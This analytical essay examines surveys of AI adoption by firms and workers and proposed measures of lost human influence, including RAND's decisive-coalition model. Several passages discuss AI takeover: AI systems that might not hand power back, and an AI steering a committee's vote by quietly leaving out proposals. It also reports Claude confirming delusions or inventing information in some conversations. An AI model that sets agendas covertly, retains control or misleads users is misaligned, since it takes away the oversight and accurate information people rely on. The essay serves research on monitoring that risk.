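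The questions about purpose don't show how much firms delegate to AI. One purpose is the organisation of business administration or management, and the form's examples for it include drafting documents, strategic decision-making and the "pre-selection screening" of job candidates. This was the most common purpose in Ireland, at 7.8% of firms. An employer whose AI picks five of 400 applicants gives the same answer as one whose AI types up minutes. The form defines AI as making predictions, recommendations or decisions "with varying levels of autonomy", but it has no question about how much autonomy a firm allows.

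### Why Europe led in one kind of survey and trailed in the other

Until late 2025, surveys of workers showed Americans using more AI at work than Europeans, while surveys of firms showed the opposite. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) brings together both kinds of survey from both sides of the Atlantic. The American figures also seemed to contradict each other, since 35% to 40% of US workers reported using AI on the job but only 5% to 7% of US firms reported using it.

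Possible explanations include workers hiding their AI use from employers, firms underestimating it, and surveys measuring different things. The St. Louis Fed blog post *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) mainly supports the last explanation. The US Census Bureau's old question covered only AI use in production, while Eurostat asked about any use. Among EU firms that used AI, only 21% used it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in administration.

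Eurostat asks businesses what they use AI for, so the researchers could work out Europe's figure under a question similar to the American one. Europe's lead disappeared under that question. Its figure was about 4%, compared with 7% in the United States in early 2025, and only Austria and Sweden were ahead of the United States.

Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. The researchers applied the European relationship between the two shares to the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production, and predicted that about 34% used it for some purpose. That would put the United States roughly level with the Netherlands. It is also close to the share of American workers who reported using AI, so the two kinds of American survey no longer seemed to contradict each other.

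The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, half of the predicted 34%. That prediction was based on the production rate in early 2025. According to a footnote to the post, the 10% rate of October 2025 would imply 45.4%. The new wording therefore raised the rate by 7 points, compared with the rise of about 35 points that the European pattern implied.

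The researchers consider two explanations for the remaining gap. The first is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. The second is that Eurostat prompts respondents with eight technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. They find the second more promising because the Bureau's more detailed supplements produced higher rates. The Bureau's two-week limit probably lowers its figure further.

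The European pattern also may not apply to the United States. In Eurostat's survey, a firm that uses AI only for advertising can tick marketing and leave production blank. The old American question offered no such alternative, so an owner who used AI only outside production may have said yes rather than appear to deny using it. If enough owners did this, the American 7% already included some use outside production, and scaling it up counted that use twice. In the Bureau's interviews, people made the opposite mistake, so both errors probably occurred, but nobody has measured their relative size.

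The researchers conclude that the disconnect between American firms and workers was "mostly illusory". They are right about the early papers that took the 5% to 7% as a sign of slow diffusion. But their conclusion overstates the effect of the wording, since most of the predicted rise did not appear when the wording changed. Giving Eurostat's list to a random half of the Census Bureau's sample for a few weeks would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the prompts.

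A survey of workers in the United States and six European countries puts the United States ahead in using generative AI at work. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* reports that 43% of US workers were using it for their jobs in early 2026. A single survey covering all seven countries is better evidence of who is ahead than a comparison of two questionnaires that differ in almost every respect. The St. Louis Fed post attributes much of the US lead to differences in the workforce and in how firms are managed. The survey's researchers have so far found no clear sign that adoption has changed employment on either side of the Atlantic.

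### American firms, workers and executives in late 2025

In a Federal Reserve note, Allen compares three American surveys that covered almost the same weeks, so differences in timing don't explain why their figures disagree. The three are the Census Bureau's survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, which is a quarterly survey of individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives.

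| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | About 20,000 firms | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000 to 6,000 people in a typical round | Generative AI "for your job" | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI |
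| Same survey | Same executives | Text generation with language models | 54% of workers are at firms that use it |

Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the executives' figures give more weight to firms with more employees. Also, 27% of the executives worked at firms with at least 250 employees, compared with about 2% of the Census Bureau's respondents. Since large firms use AI more, this raises the executives' figure.

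This explanation accounts for less of the gap than Allen suggests. The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted rate for that winter was 32%, so weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The larger firms in the executive survey can't explain the rest either. Almost a year later, firms with at least 250 employees in the Census Bureau's survey had an average rate of only about 41%, so even a sample made up entirely of such firms would have fallen far short of 78%.

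The list of technologies probably matters more. The executives' list included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. The gap between 78% and 54% implies that about a quarter of workers worked at firms that used something on the list but did not use a language model to generate text. A factory with a robot arm from 2015 could belong to this group, and its manager might well answer no when the Census Bureau asks whether the business uses AI.

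The figures also depend on who answers the survey. Executives may know about AI systems that a bookkeeper filling in a government form does not. But Allen points out that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas a few years ago security worries gave firms a reason to keep quiet about it. Executives expect larger productivity gains and lower employment from AI than workers do. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, which seems the best use of it.

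Firms and workers disagree less than it appears from the headline figures. If 41% of workers use generative AI and only 32% work at firms that report using any AI, at least 9% of workers must use it at a workplace that reports none. Some of that gap comes from timing, because the question to workers has no time limit. 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, which lowers the minimum to 3%. The populations also differ, since the Census Bureau leaves out government bodies and self-employed people. Both points are consistent with Allen's view that use without the employer's knowledge is no longer a main reason for the differences, although 3% is only a minimum and the true share could be much higher.

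The levels may be uncertain, but firms and workers rank industries in nearly the same order.

| Industry | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

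The order of the sectors is the same in both columns, except that professional services and finance, which have almost equal figures in each, swap places. Two surveys with different respondents and different questions are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. A claim that AI is more common in finance than in restaurants is therefore much more reliable than a claim about how common it is in either.

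How often people use AI is a better measure of how much they depend on it than whether they use it at all. In November 2025, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, less than a third of all who used it for their jobs. When the Atlanta Fed asked executives about their own use, the most common answer (35%) was up to an hour a week. Someone who uses AI for an hour a week can't have handed over most of her work to it, though she could still delegate an important decision. None of the three surveys covers what people let AI do without checking it.

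### The European Central Bank's 70% and 7%

In Europe, too, a central bank found much higher AI use among firms than the statistical offices did. A study by Annalisa Ferrando and three colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) used answers from about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries in June and December 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, about 70% of firms reported some use of AI, but only 7% described their use as significant. Another survey, reported in EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies use AI.

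The ECB's 70% is three and a half times Eurostat's 20% for the same year. The ECB distinguished between degrees of use, and it is easier to report a little use than to answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A firm whose accountant sometimes asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet formula may well report limited use to the ECB but answer no to Eurostat. Different mixes of firms probably also contribute to the gap. The St. Louis Fed post attributes much of the high adoption in two other surveys, one by the European Investment Bank and one of senior executives, to weighting.

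The 7% figure is more useful because it separates firms that think AI matters to them from firms that have only tried it. About one adopter in ten thinks it matters. In the American data, fewer than 2% of all firms had handed AI a moderate or large number of employees' tasks, which also suggests that AI can be widely adopted without much delegation.

Still, each firm decides for itself what counts as "significant" use, and its answer may not reflect how much it delegates to AI. A hotel that lets AI set every room price might call its use limited because it has only one AI system, while an architecture practice might report significant use because everyone sketches with AI all day, even though the architects still make every choice.

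Surveys of European workers disagree about as much as surveys of firms. In Eurostat's 2025 data, about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI for work in the previous three months. Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреждава* reports a December 2026 speech in which the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said more than half of euro-area workers use AI at work, double the share in 2024. Eurostat's figure includes people without jobs. If three quarters of that age group work, a fifth of everyone is about 27% of workers. Much of the remaining difference could come from a year's growth and from "AI" being a broader term than "generative AI", but we can't tell how much from these figures.

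The ECB study found no evidence of job losses from AI, and firms said they expected employment to grow. They adopted AI mainly to improve business processes and secondarily to lower staff costs. But expectations are weak evidence about jobs, since a firm can plan to hire and then find that it doesn't need to.

In the December round, about 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI, by an average of 18 percentage points. The round also included a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field. The researchers told some firms about their competitors' past investment in AI. Those firms then expected future adoption to be about 4 points higher and raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 points.

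The firms that received the information were chosen at random, so the information probably caused the change in plans. This matters for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and his co-authors expect to spread partly through competition between firms. The experiment shows that firms respond to one another, but not why. A firm may invest because it fears falling behind or because it takes a competitor's spending as evidence that the technology works. The effect was also small, and it concerned planned investment, which may never lead a firm to hand a decision to AI.

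## The OECD's AI observatory and the Stanford AI Index

The OECD and Stanford University mostly gather figures on AI from statistical offices, companies and researchers, put them into a common form and republish them. For 2025, the OECD reports that 20.2% of firms used AI, while the Stanford AI Index reports that 88% of organisations did. The figures differ mostly because they come from different groups of respondents.

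### The observatory and the adoption database

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory is a website with a database of national AI strategies and laws, indicators on subjects such as investment and research, and a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. The OECD's figures on AI adoption come from a separate database on information and communication technology (ICT), which also covers websites, cloud computing and online sales.

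The observatory covers governments, which the business surveys leave out, but it has little information about what they delegate to AI. If a ministry announces an AI system for benefit claims, the policy database can include the announcement, but it won't show how many claims the system decides or how often officials overrule it. The incident monitor depends on press coverage, so it may include a system that wrongly refuses a thousand claims but won't include one that takes over the same decisions without a scandal. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that governments delegate more, that AI fails more often, or that more journalists write about AI.

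The ICT database has 59 indicators from two sources, according to the OECD's *ICT Access And Usage By Businesses*. The OECD collects official data from ten countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. For members of the European Statistical System, it uses Eurostat's yearly survey.

### What the OECD average covers

OECD data show that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. In 2025, 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI. The American think tank ITIF (2026), citing OECD data, reports that 36.8% of individuals used generative AI. The rate was 41.1% among employed people, whether or not they used it at work, and 12.5% among retired and other inactive people.

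The firm average covers only the countries "where data are available". It isn't a world figure, because China and India are not OECD members. Among the 38 members, Chile, Costa Rica, Israel and the United Kingdom are neither on the list of ten nor in the European Statistical System, so the average probably leaves them out. Countries can also be missing for single years. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a G7 paper that uses OECD work, has no figure for Canada in 2023 or France in 2025 in its table of national adoption rates.

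Gaps like these can distort a trend. Suppose three countries have adoption rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which average 20%. If the first two each gain two points the next year and the third doesn't report, the average falls to 17%, although adoption rose in both countries that reported.

The OECD reconciles national definitions mainly in advance, through a model survey that countries can adapt. Where countries depart from it, the database describes each country's method in a separate file. An OECD paper written for the observatory also compares the definitions of AI and the wording of the questions across countries. Still, the G7 (2025) paper warns that comparability remains limited because survey methods vary.

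The OECD's 20.2% is not independent confirmation of Eurostat's 20.0% for the EU, because 22 of the OECD's 38 members are also in the EU and their data come from the same Eurostat survey.

### A lesson in sampling

For one of the OECD's own surveys, companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and Wolt sent an online questionnaire to small and medium-sized businesses on their platforms. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, report that 61% of the businesses that replied used AI. In the OECD's official data for 2025, the rate was 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones.

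Bianchini and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how respondents were recruited, since a shop that sells through Amazon is already comfortable with digital tools. About 74% of respondents were self-employed or had fewer than ten employees, while the official category of small firms starts at ten. This makes the result more surprising, because larger firms were more likely to use AI among the Japanese respondents, and so the many tiny businesses should have lowered the sample's rate.

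More replies would not have solved the problem. The survey had 2,018 replies, which in a random sample would give a margin of error of about two percentage points, while the gap with the official figures is 31 to 44 points. If the platforms had recruited ten times as many businesses in the same way, the margin of error would have shrunk, but the sample would still have consisted of businesses on digital platforms.

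The replies were also spread very unevenly across countries. Japan supplied 1,376 of them, while Finland and the United States supplied 23 each. To stop Japan from dominating the results, Bianchini and colleagues gave each of the 12 countries the same weight. Each American business therefore counted about 60 times as much as each Japanese one. If one American business had changed its answer, the US rate would have moved by 4.3 points and the overall average by almost 0.4. The weighting apparently made little difference here, because the unweighted share of businesses that answered the questions for AI users (1,240 of them) is also 61%.

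The OECD states in the paper's abstract that the sample is not representative. Earlier, in late 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized businesses in seven countries using a design it describes as representative. A representative survey is the better basis for estimating how many businesses use AI.

The online survey is more useful on how its respondents use AI. Among AI users, 76% relied on standard tools for isolated tasks. Only 3.6% used agents, mostly for multi-step work such as managing bookings or invoices. Because the sample leans towards businesses that are keen on technology, the true rate among all small businesses that use AI is probably below 3.6%, which makes the figure a rough upper limit. However, Bianchini and colleagues also give 3.6% as the share of AI users that had advanced AI across most of the business, so it is unclear whether the figure includes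 every business with an agent.

### Where Stanford's 88% and 53% come from

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has produced the AI Index since 2017. It covers technical performance, research, policy, public opinion and the economy. Two adoption figures from the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) have made headlines.

| Headline | Survey | Respondents | Question |
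|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of organisations | The consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, 2025 | People at organisations around the world; the chapter doesn't give the number | Does your organisation use AI in at least one business function? |
| 53% of the population | Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, 2025 | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Do you use generative AI? |

The 88% is the share of respondents who say their organisation uses AI, although the chapter's highlights present it as a share of organisations. If two people from the same bank respond, the bank may count twice.

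Large companies also have far more weight in McKinsey's survey than they have among businesses in general. Overall, 43% of respondents expected AI to make little or no difference to the size of their workforce, including 38% of those at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and 47% of those at smaller ones. These figures imply that roughly two fifths of the weight came from the billion-dollar organisations (0.44 × 38 + 0.56 × 47 ≈ 43).

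But firm size can't explain the whole gap with official statistics, because even among large firms the OECD's rate is only 52%. The rest probably comes from who agrees to answer a consulting firm's questions about AI, and perhaps from how the questions are worded. Stanford HAI describes the survey results as self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive". The 88%, up from 78% a year earlier, is therefore better evidence that AI use is growing among McKinsey's respondents than of how many organisations use it.

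The 53% is easier to misread. It describes the United States, but Stanford HAI presents it as "population-level adoption" and adds, in the same highlight, that the United States ranks 24th in the world, at 28.3%. A reader could easily take the 53% for a global figure that the United States falls far below. The 28.3% is an estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and the chapter doesn't explain why it is barely half the 53%. Elsewhere the chapter puts use among American adults at 56% in early 2026.

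The claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet depends on the start date chosen for each. Stanford HAI counts from 1981 for computers, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. In 1981 a family had to buy an expensive machine, but by 2022 most Americans already owned a device that could run ChatGPT for free. The comparison therefore shows how easy chatbots are to try, but it provides very little evidence of how much people depend on them.

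### Agents and the limits of measurement

The results most relevant to delegation concern agents and also come from McKinsey's 2025 survey. For most business functions, a majority of respondents reported no use of agents. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two thirds or more reported none. In nearly every function, fewer than 10% had moved beyond trials to wider use. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering and 22% in IT.

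These figures qualify the 88%, since they come from the same respondents and show that few of them had made extensive use of agents. They predate the growth in large requests to Codex between December 2025 and May 2026, so they are probably too low for late 2026.

The survey's stages, from experimenting to fully scaled, describe how widely an organisation uses agents, not how much authority the agents have. An insurer might use agents throughout the company to book meeting rooms, while a competitor runs a small pilot in which an agent settles claims without review. The first insurer would report the more advanced stage, but the second has delegated far more important decisions.

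Stanford HAI also reprints Anthropic's automation share for 2025 and concludes that automation is becoming more common. The Index leaves out Anthropic's caveat about a change in classifier.

The chapter compares this usage with a survey by Shao and colleagues, who asked workers which of 844 tasks they would like AI to take over. The tasks with the strongest demand for automation made up only 1.3% of the use of Claude's chat service. Usage data are therefore a poor guide to which tasks people want to delegate. Part of the difference may arise because programmers are heavily overrepresented among Claude's users.

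AI's effects could also become harder to measure as people delegate more. The research organisation METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI than without it. METR could not replicate the result later, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Such experiments need people to do some of their work unaided, so that researchers can compare it with the work done using AI. This reluctance is weak evidence of dependence, since people also dislike giving up tools that merely make work more pleasant.

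### Stanford's labour-market dashboards

A yearly report is slow for a technology that changes within months. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which is part of HAI, launched three dashboards that it updates more often.

| Dashboard | Data | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Payroll records from the company ADP | Employment by age and by how exposed an occupation is to AI |
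| Transformation Tracker (at first called the Takeoff Tracker) | Twelve indicators, covering areas such as productivity and capital | Signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth |
| Adoption Monitor | Surveys of workers and firms, and international data | Current and expected use of AI |

The Canaries Dashboard is named after a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who treated young workers in jobs exposed to AI as an early warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page shows that, since ChatGPT appeared, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen noticeably in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown in the other three. The pattern weakens with age and eventually disappears. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up just 7.0% of employment in the sample at the start.

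The lab also combined the payroll records with Anthropic's data. Among these young workers, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where more of the Claude use was automation. The amount of augmentation had no clear relationship with employment. This finding comes closer than anything else in the two collections to connecting delegation with a consequence, and it required both datasets.

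However, the dashboard makes this connection by occupation, not by employer, so it can't show whether the firms that employ fewer young bookkeepers are the ones that handed bookkeeping to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautioned in August that the payroll data alone can't establish how much of the divergence generative AI caused. In contrast to the payroll pattern, the AI Index chapter also reports that unemployment rose less in the most exposed occupations (0.30 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.94 points) between 2022 and early 2025.

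The choice of firms is another limitation. As of its 21 October update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) used a five-year balanced sample, which followed the same ADP clients throughout. This prevents new clients from looking like new jobs. But it also leaves out a company founded in 2024 with three employees and dozens of agents, and an older competitor that closed because of it. The sample therefore can't capture jobs that new firms never create because of AI, which are an important form of replacement.

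In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no evidence of explosive growth in seven of the Transformation Tracker's 12 indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. It sees no decisive evidence overall. Even decisive evidence of explosive growth would not show who controls the economy.

The Adoption Monitor displays surveys that disagree about whether the use of generative AI for work is growing. Hartley and colleagues found that it had fallen, while Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey found that it was still rising towards 50%. Showing all three results is better than choosing one for a headline, because readers can at least see how uncertain the figure is.

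### What republishing adds and what it can't repair

The main benefit of a collection is that readers can compare countries and years. In official OECD data, for example, the gap in AI use between large and small firms widened from 23.4 percentage points in 2023 to 34.6 in 2025. Finding this trend requires the same measure for many countries over several years, and few readers could assemble that from national websites. A regular publication also keeps a series going after the first researchers have moved on, and a well-known one brings obscure statistics to people who would never look for them.

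The same visibility spreads mistakes. In the economy chapter of the AI Index, several of the highlights differ from the more detailed results.

| Subject | In the highlights | In the detailed text or chart |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use generative AI | 70% | 79% |
| AI use in the United Arab Emirates | 54% | 64% |
| Fall of nearly 20% in employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 | Since 2024 | Since a peak in 2022 |

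*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary on Stanford's website, repeats both the 54% figure and the 2024 date. The wrong date is the most serious error because it makes a decline over about three years look much more sudden. Careful editing could correct all of these errors.

Stanford and the OECD can't correct the sample of a survey they republish or add a question it didn't ask. Social Europe's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* argues that evidence on adoption relies on what people and businesses report about themselves, while AI companies hold the more reliable usage data, and it calls for rules that would give researchers access. Without such rules, Stanford and the OECD can republish only the usage data that companies choose to release, and they have little means of checking it.

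Neither collection appears to have an indicator of delegated decisions. Eurostat's merged item on automating work or assisting in decisions is the closest measure the OECD could use for European countries. The AI Index includes McKinsey's stages of agent use and Anthropic's automation share, but neither shows what an AI system may decide or whether a person can overrule it.

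## Attempts to measure human influence directly

A few researchers have tried to define direct measures of human influence, and two Anthropic studies come close to measuring it for individual users. The researchers' proposals define influence more clearly than any survey does, but almost no data has been collected using them. Anthropic's studies contain plenty of data, mostly about people's private decisions and programming work, and very little about how companies, courts or governments decide.

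### What Kulveit and colleagues want measured

In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues ask for separate measures for the economy, culture and the state, and for narrower systems such as research and education. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. The right-hand column of the table lists what each of their main proposals would mostly measure.

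| Area | Proposed measure | What it would mostly capture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP | How much AI produces |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Delegation of decisions |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Delegation of payments |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Adoption by those who produce it |
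| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Use and attachment |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Adoption and delegation |
| State | How well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Influence |

The economic proposals start from labour's share of GDP, which in the United States has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share separately from those of labour and capital. That would be difficult, because whoever owns the AI system receives its earnings. A statistician would have to decide how to divide a solicitor's fee between the AI that drafted the contract and the solicitor who checked it. A large AI share also wouldn't show whether owners direct everything their systems do or have stopped paying attention.

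Unsupervised spending is a more practical measure, since a payment has an amount, a date and often a record of who approved it. The share of corporate decisions made "primarily" by AI measures influence more directly, but it depends on what "primarily" means. The hospital whose AI shortlisted five of 400 applicants, for example, would probably report that people had made the decision.

Legislation is a doubtful proxy. Tax law was long and obscure well before language models, and now that citizens can ask a chatbot to explain it, the law could become more complex while people understand it better. Only one item in the table, the effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes, concerns influence itself, and the list includes no method for measuring it.

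Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how changes in one area affect the others, for example through AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power. They leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

### RAND's formal model

Moon and Boudreaux attempt a more exact definition in their report for RAND. They start from the idea of a *decisive coalition* in social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. On a board that decides by majority, any majority is a decisive coalition. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls the member of a one-person decisive coalition a dictator. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member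 would stop it from being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. In the usual sense of these terms, they record the following:

| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| Distribution of decisive coalitions | Which groups can settle which choices |
| Minimal coalition size | How many members it takes to settle a choice |
| Composition of minimal coalitions | How many of those members are people and how many are AI systems |

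In the model, people can lose agency in three ways: fewer people hold decision-making roles ("human disenfranchisement"), AI systems have decision-making power of their own ("AI enfranchisement"), or AI systems control the agenda, as with the hospital's shortlist.

In the end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, so nobody outside it can settle anything. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from an end state in which AI is in control. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to exercise it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complex.

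The end state, as summarised, covers any concentration of power, whoever holds it. A committee of five people that can act only unanimously fits the description, because its one decisive coalition is the whole committee. So does a family firm whose owner decides everything. Neither has lost any influence to AI, so anyone monitoring for that loss would have to check who is in the decisive coalitions as well as how many there are. The broad definition is still useful because it would capture the extreme concentration of power in a few human hands that some critics of Kulveit's hypothesis think more likely.

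### A committee of five

An invented example shows how the metrics behave. A town's planning committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, and all of them consist of people. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time. With *h* people left on the committee, the number of minimal coalitions made up only of people is:

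*all-human minimal coalitions = h(h − 1)(h − 2) ÷ 6*

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average number of people per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, even though people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but all three must agree to win without an AI vote. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide the outcome alone if they vote together, as copies of the same model may well do. Minimal coalition size is three in every row, so a monitor who tracked only that metric would not see control shift from people to AI systems.

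The size of the minimal coalition does change when seats disappear. If the town cuts the committee from five people to three, two members are enough to settle a question. If it then keeps only the chair, who relies on AI for everything her colleagues used to do, the minimal coalition has one member. The committee has then reached the formal end state, although the coalition's composition is still entirely human.

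Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose all five seats belong to people again, and an AI system without a vote reviews three proposals for a vacant site (housing, a park and a school) and sends two of them to the committee. Two members prefer housing, then the park, then the school. Two others prefer the park, then the school, then housing. The fifth prefers the school, then housing, then the park.

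| Proposals the AI sends to the committee | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and the park | 3 to 2 | Housing |
| The park and the school | 4 to 1 | The park |
| The school and housing | 3 to 2 | The school |

The AI can make any of the three proposals win by choosing which one to leave out, even though only people vote and they all vote honestly. It would have less power if one proposal could beat both of the others. The AI could then block that proposal by leaving it out, but it could never make the least popular one win.

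An analyst who counts only the voting members would find all three metrics unchanged, with ten minimal coalitions of three people each. If the analyst also counted the AI as a participant, each minimal coalition would have four members, because a proposal now needs the AI to pass it on and three people to vote for it. The AI would belong to every minimal coalition, which gives it a veto. The metrics can therefore capture agenda control, but only if the analyst already knows that an AI system sets the agenda.

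### The data the model would need

To calculate the metrics for a real institution, a researcher would need to know which people and AI systems take part in a decision, what rule they follow, and which options had already been removed. Boards, courts and legislatures have written rules and often keep records of votes. Markets are harder to measure, because nobody votes on the price of coffee and it is unclear which coalition set it. Moon and Boudreaux consider the metrics applicable to a wide variety of decisions, but the metrics seem much better suited to committees than to the economy, where Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the loss of influence to occur.

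Written rules can also give a false picture of who has power. If one councillor always votes as the AI recommends, she counts as a person in the metrics, although the committee behaves as if the AI held her seat. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He thinks the trend matters most, because even if each act of delegation is sensible, thousands of them can leave no person deciding anything.

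Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If a panel rejects 2% of the AI's recommendations, it may have checked every case and agreed with the other 98%, or it may have objected only when an error was too obvious to miss. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the panel has stopped checking the recommendations.

Nobody appears to have data across many institutions on how often people override AI recommendations. A benefits office could count its officials' overrides if its software recorded both the recommendation and the decision. The business surveys don't ask about overrides, and AI developers' usage logs end before the officials decide.

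Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and other organisations track the human share of decisive coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. They also suggest considering a minimum number of people in any decisive coalition in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. RAND is also developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The coalition model can be used to describe a loss of human influence, but it has not yet provided evidence that one is happening.

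### Adoption figures under another name

The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard for following gradual disempowerment. It has places for three key indicators and a feed of recent news, and its stated aim is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. Three indicators could cover only a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues ask for, and the choice of indicators also matters. The share of firms that use AI would measure adoption even if a dashboard presented it as a measure of influence. The amount that AI systems spend without anyone's approval would at least measure delegation.

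Many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. Suppose AI writes all the code at two software companies. At the first, the programmers decide what to build, understand how it works and finish projects they could never have attempted before. At the second, they no longer understand the product and release whatever the agent proposes. The share of code written by AI is 100% at both companies. Many people would also see a rise to 100% as good news because the AI is doing so much useful work, and at the first company they would be right.

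One remedy is to combine adoption figures with interviews and other social-science studies of people who use AI in a particular way or industry. An interviewer could ask the programmers at both companies when they last rejected an agent's design and why. Anthropic similarly combined a survey and interviews of its own engineers and researchers with records from Claude Code. The employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Such studies can show how people feel about their work and which skills they think they are losing, which usage logs don't record.

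Interviews are a good way to detect losses of influence that people can notice. They would not help much with the planning committee, whose members could truthfully report that they had discussed the proposals and voted freely. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options that an AI has excluded. To detect it, an interviewer would also need the list of proposals that the AI received.

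### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI system. Its researchers, from Anthropic and outside institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of them also wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distorted beliefs,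 value judgments and actions in the remaining conversations, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary gives the rates for the severe level.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
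| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

This study considers whether people use Claude to inform their judgment or to replace it, which Anthropic's automation share does not measure. The woman who took Claude's advice on pension plans, for example, could have been doing either. The study found that when Claude decided for users, they had usually asked it to. They requested verdicts and scripts, and seldom pushed back.

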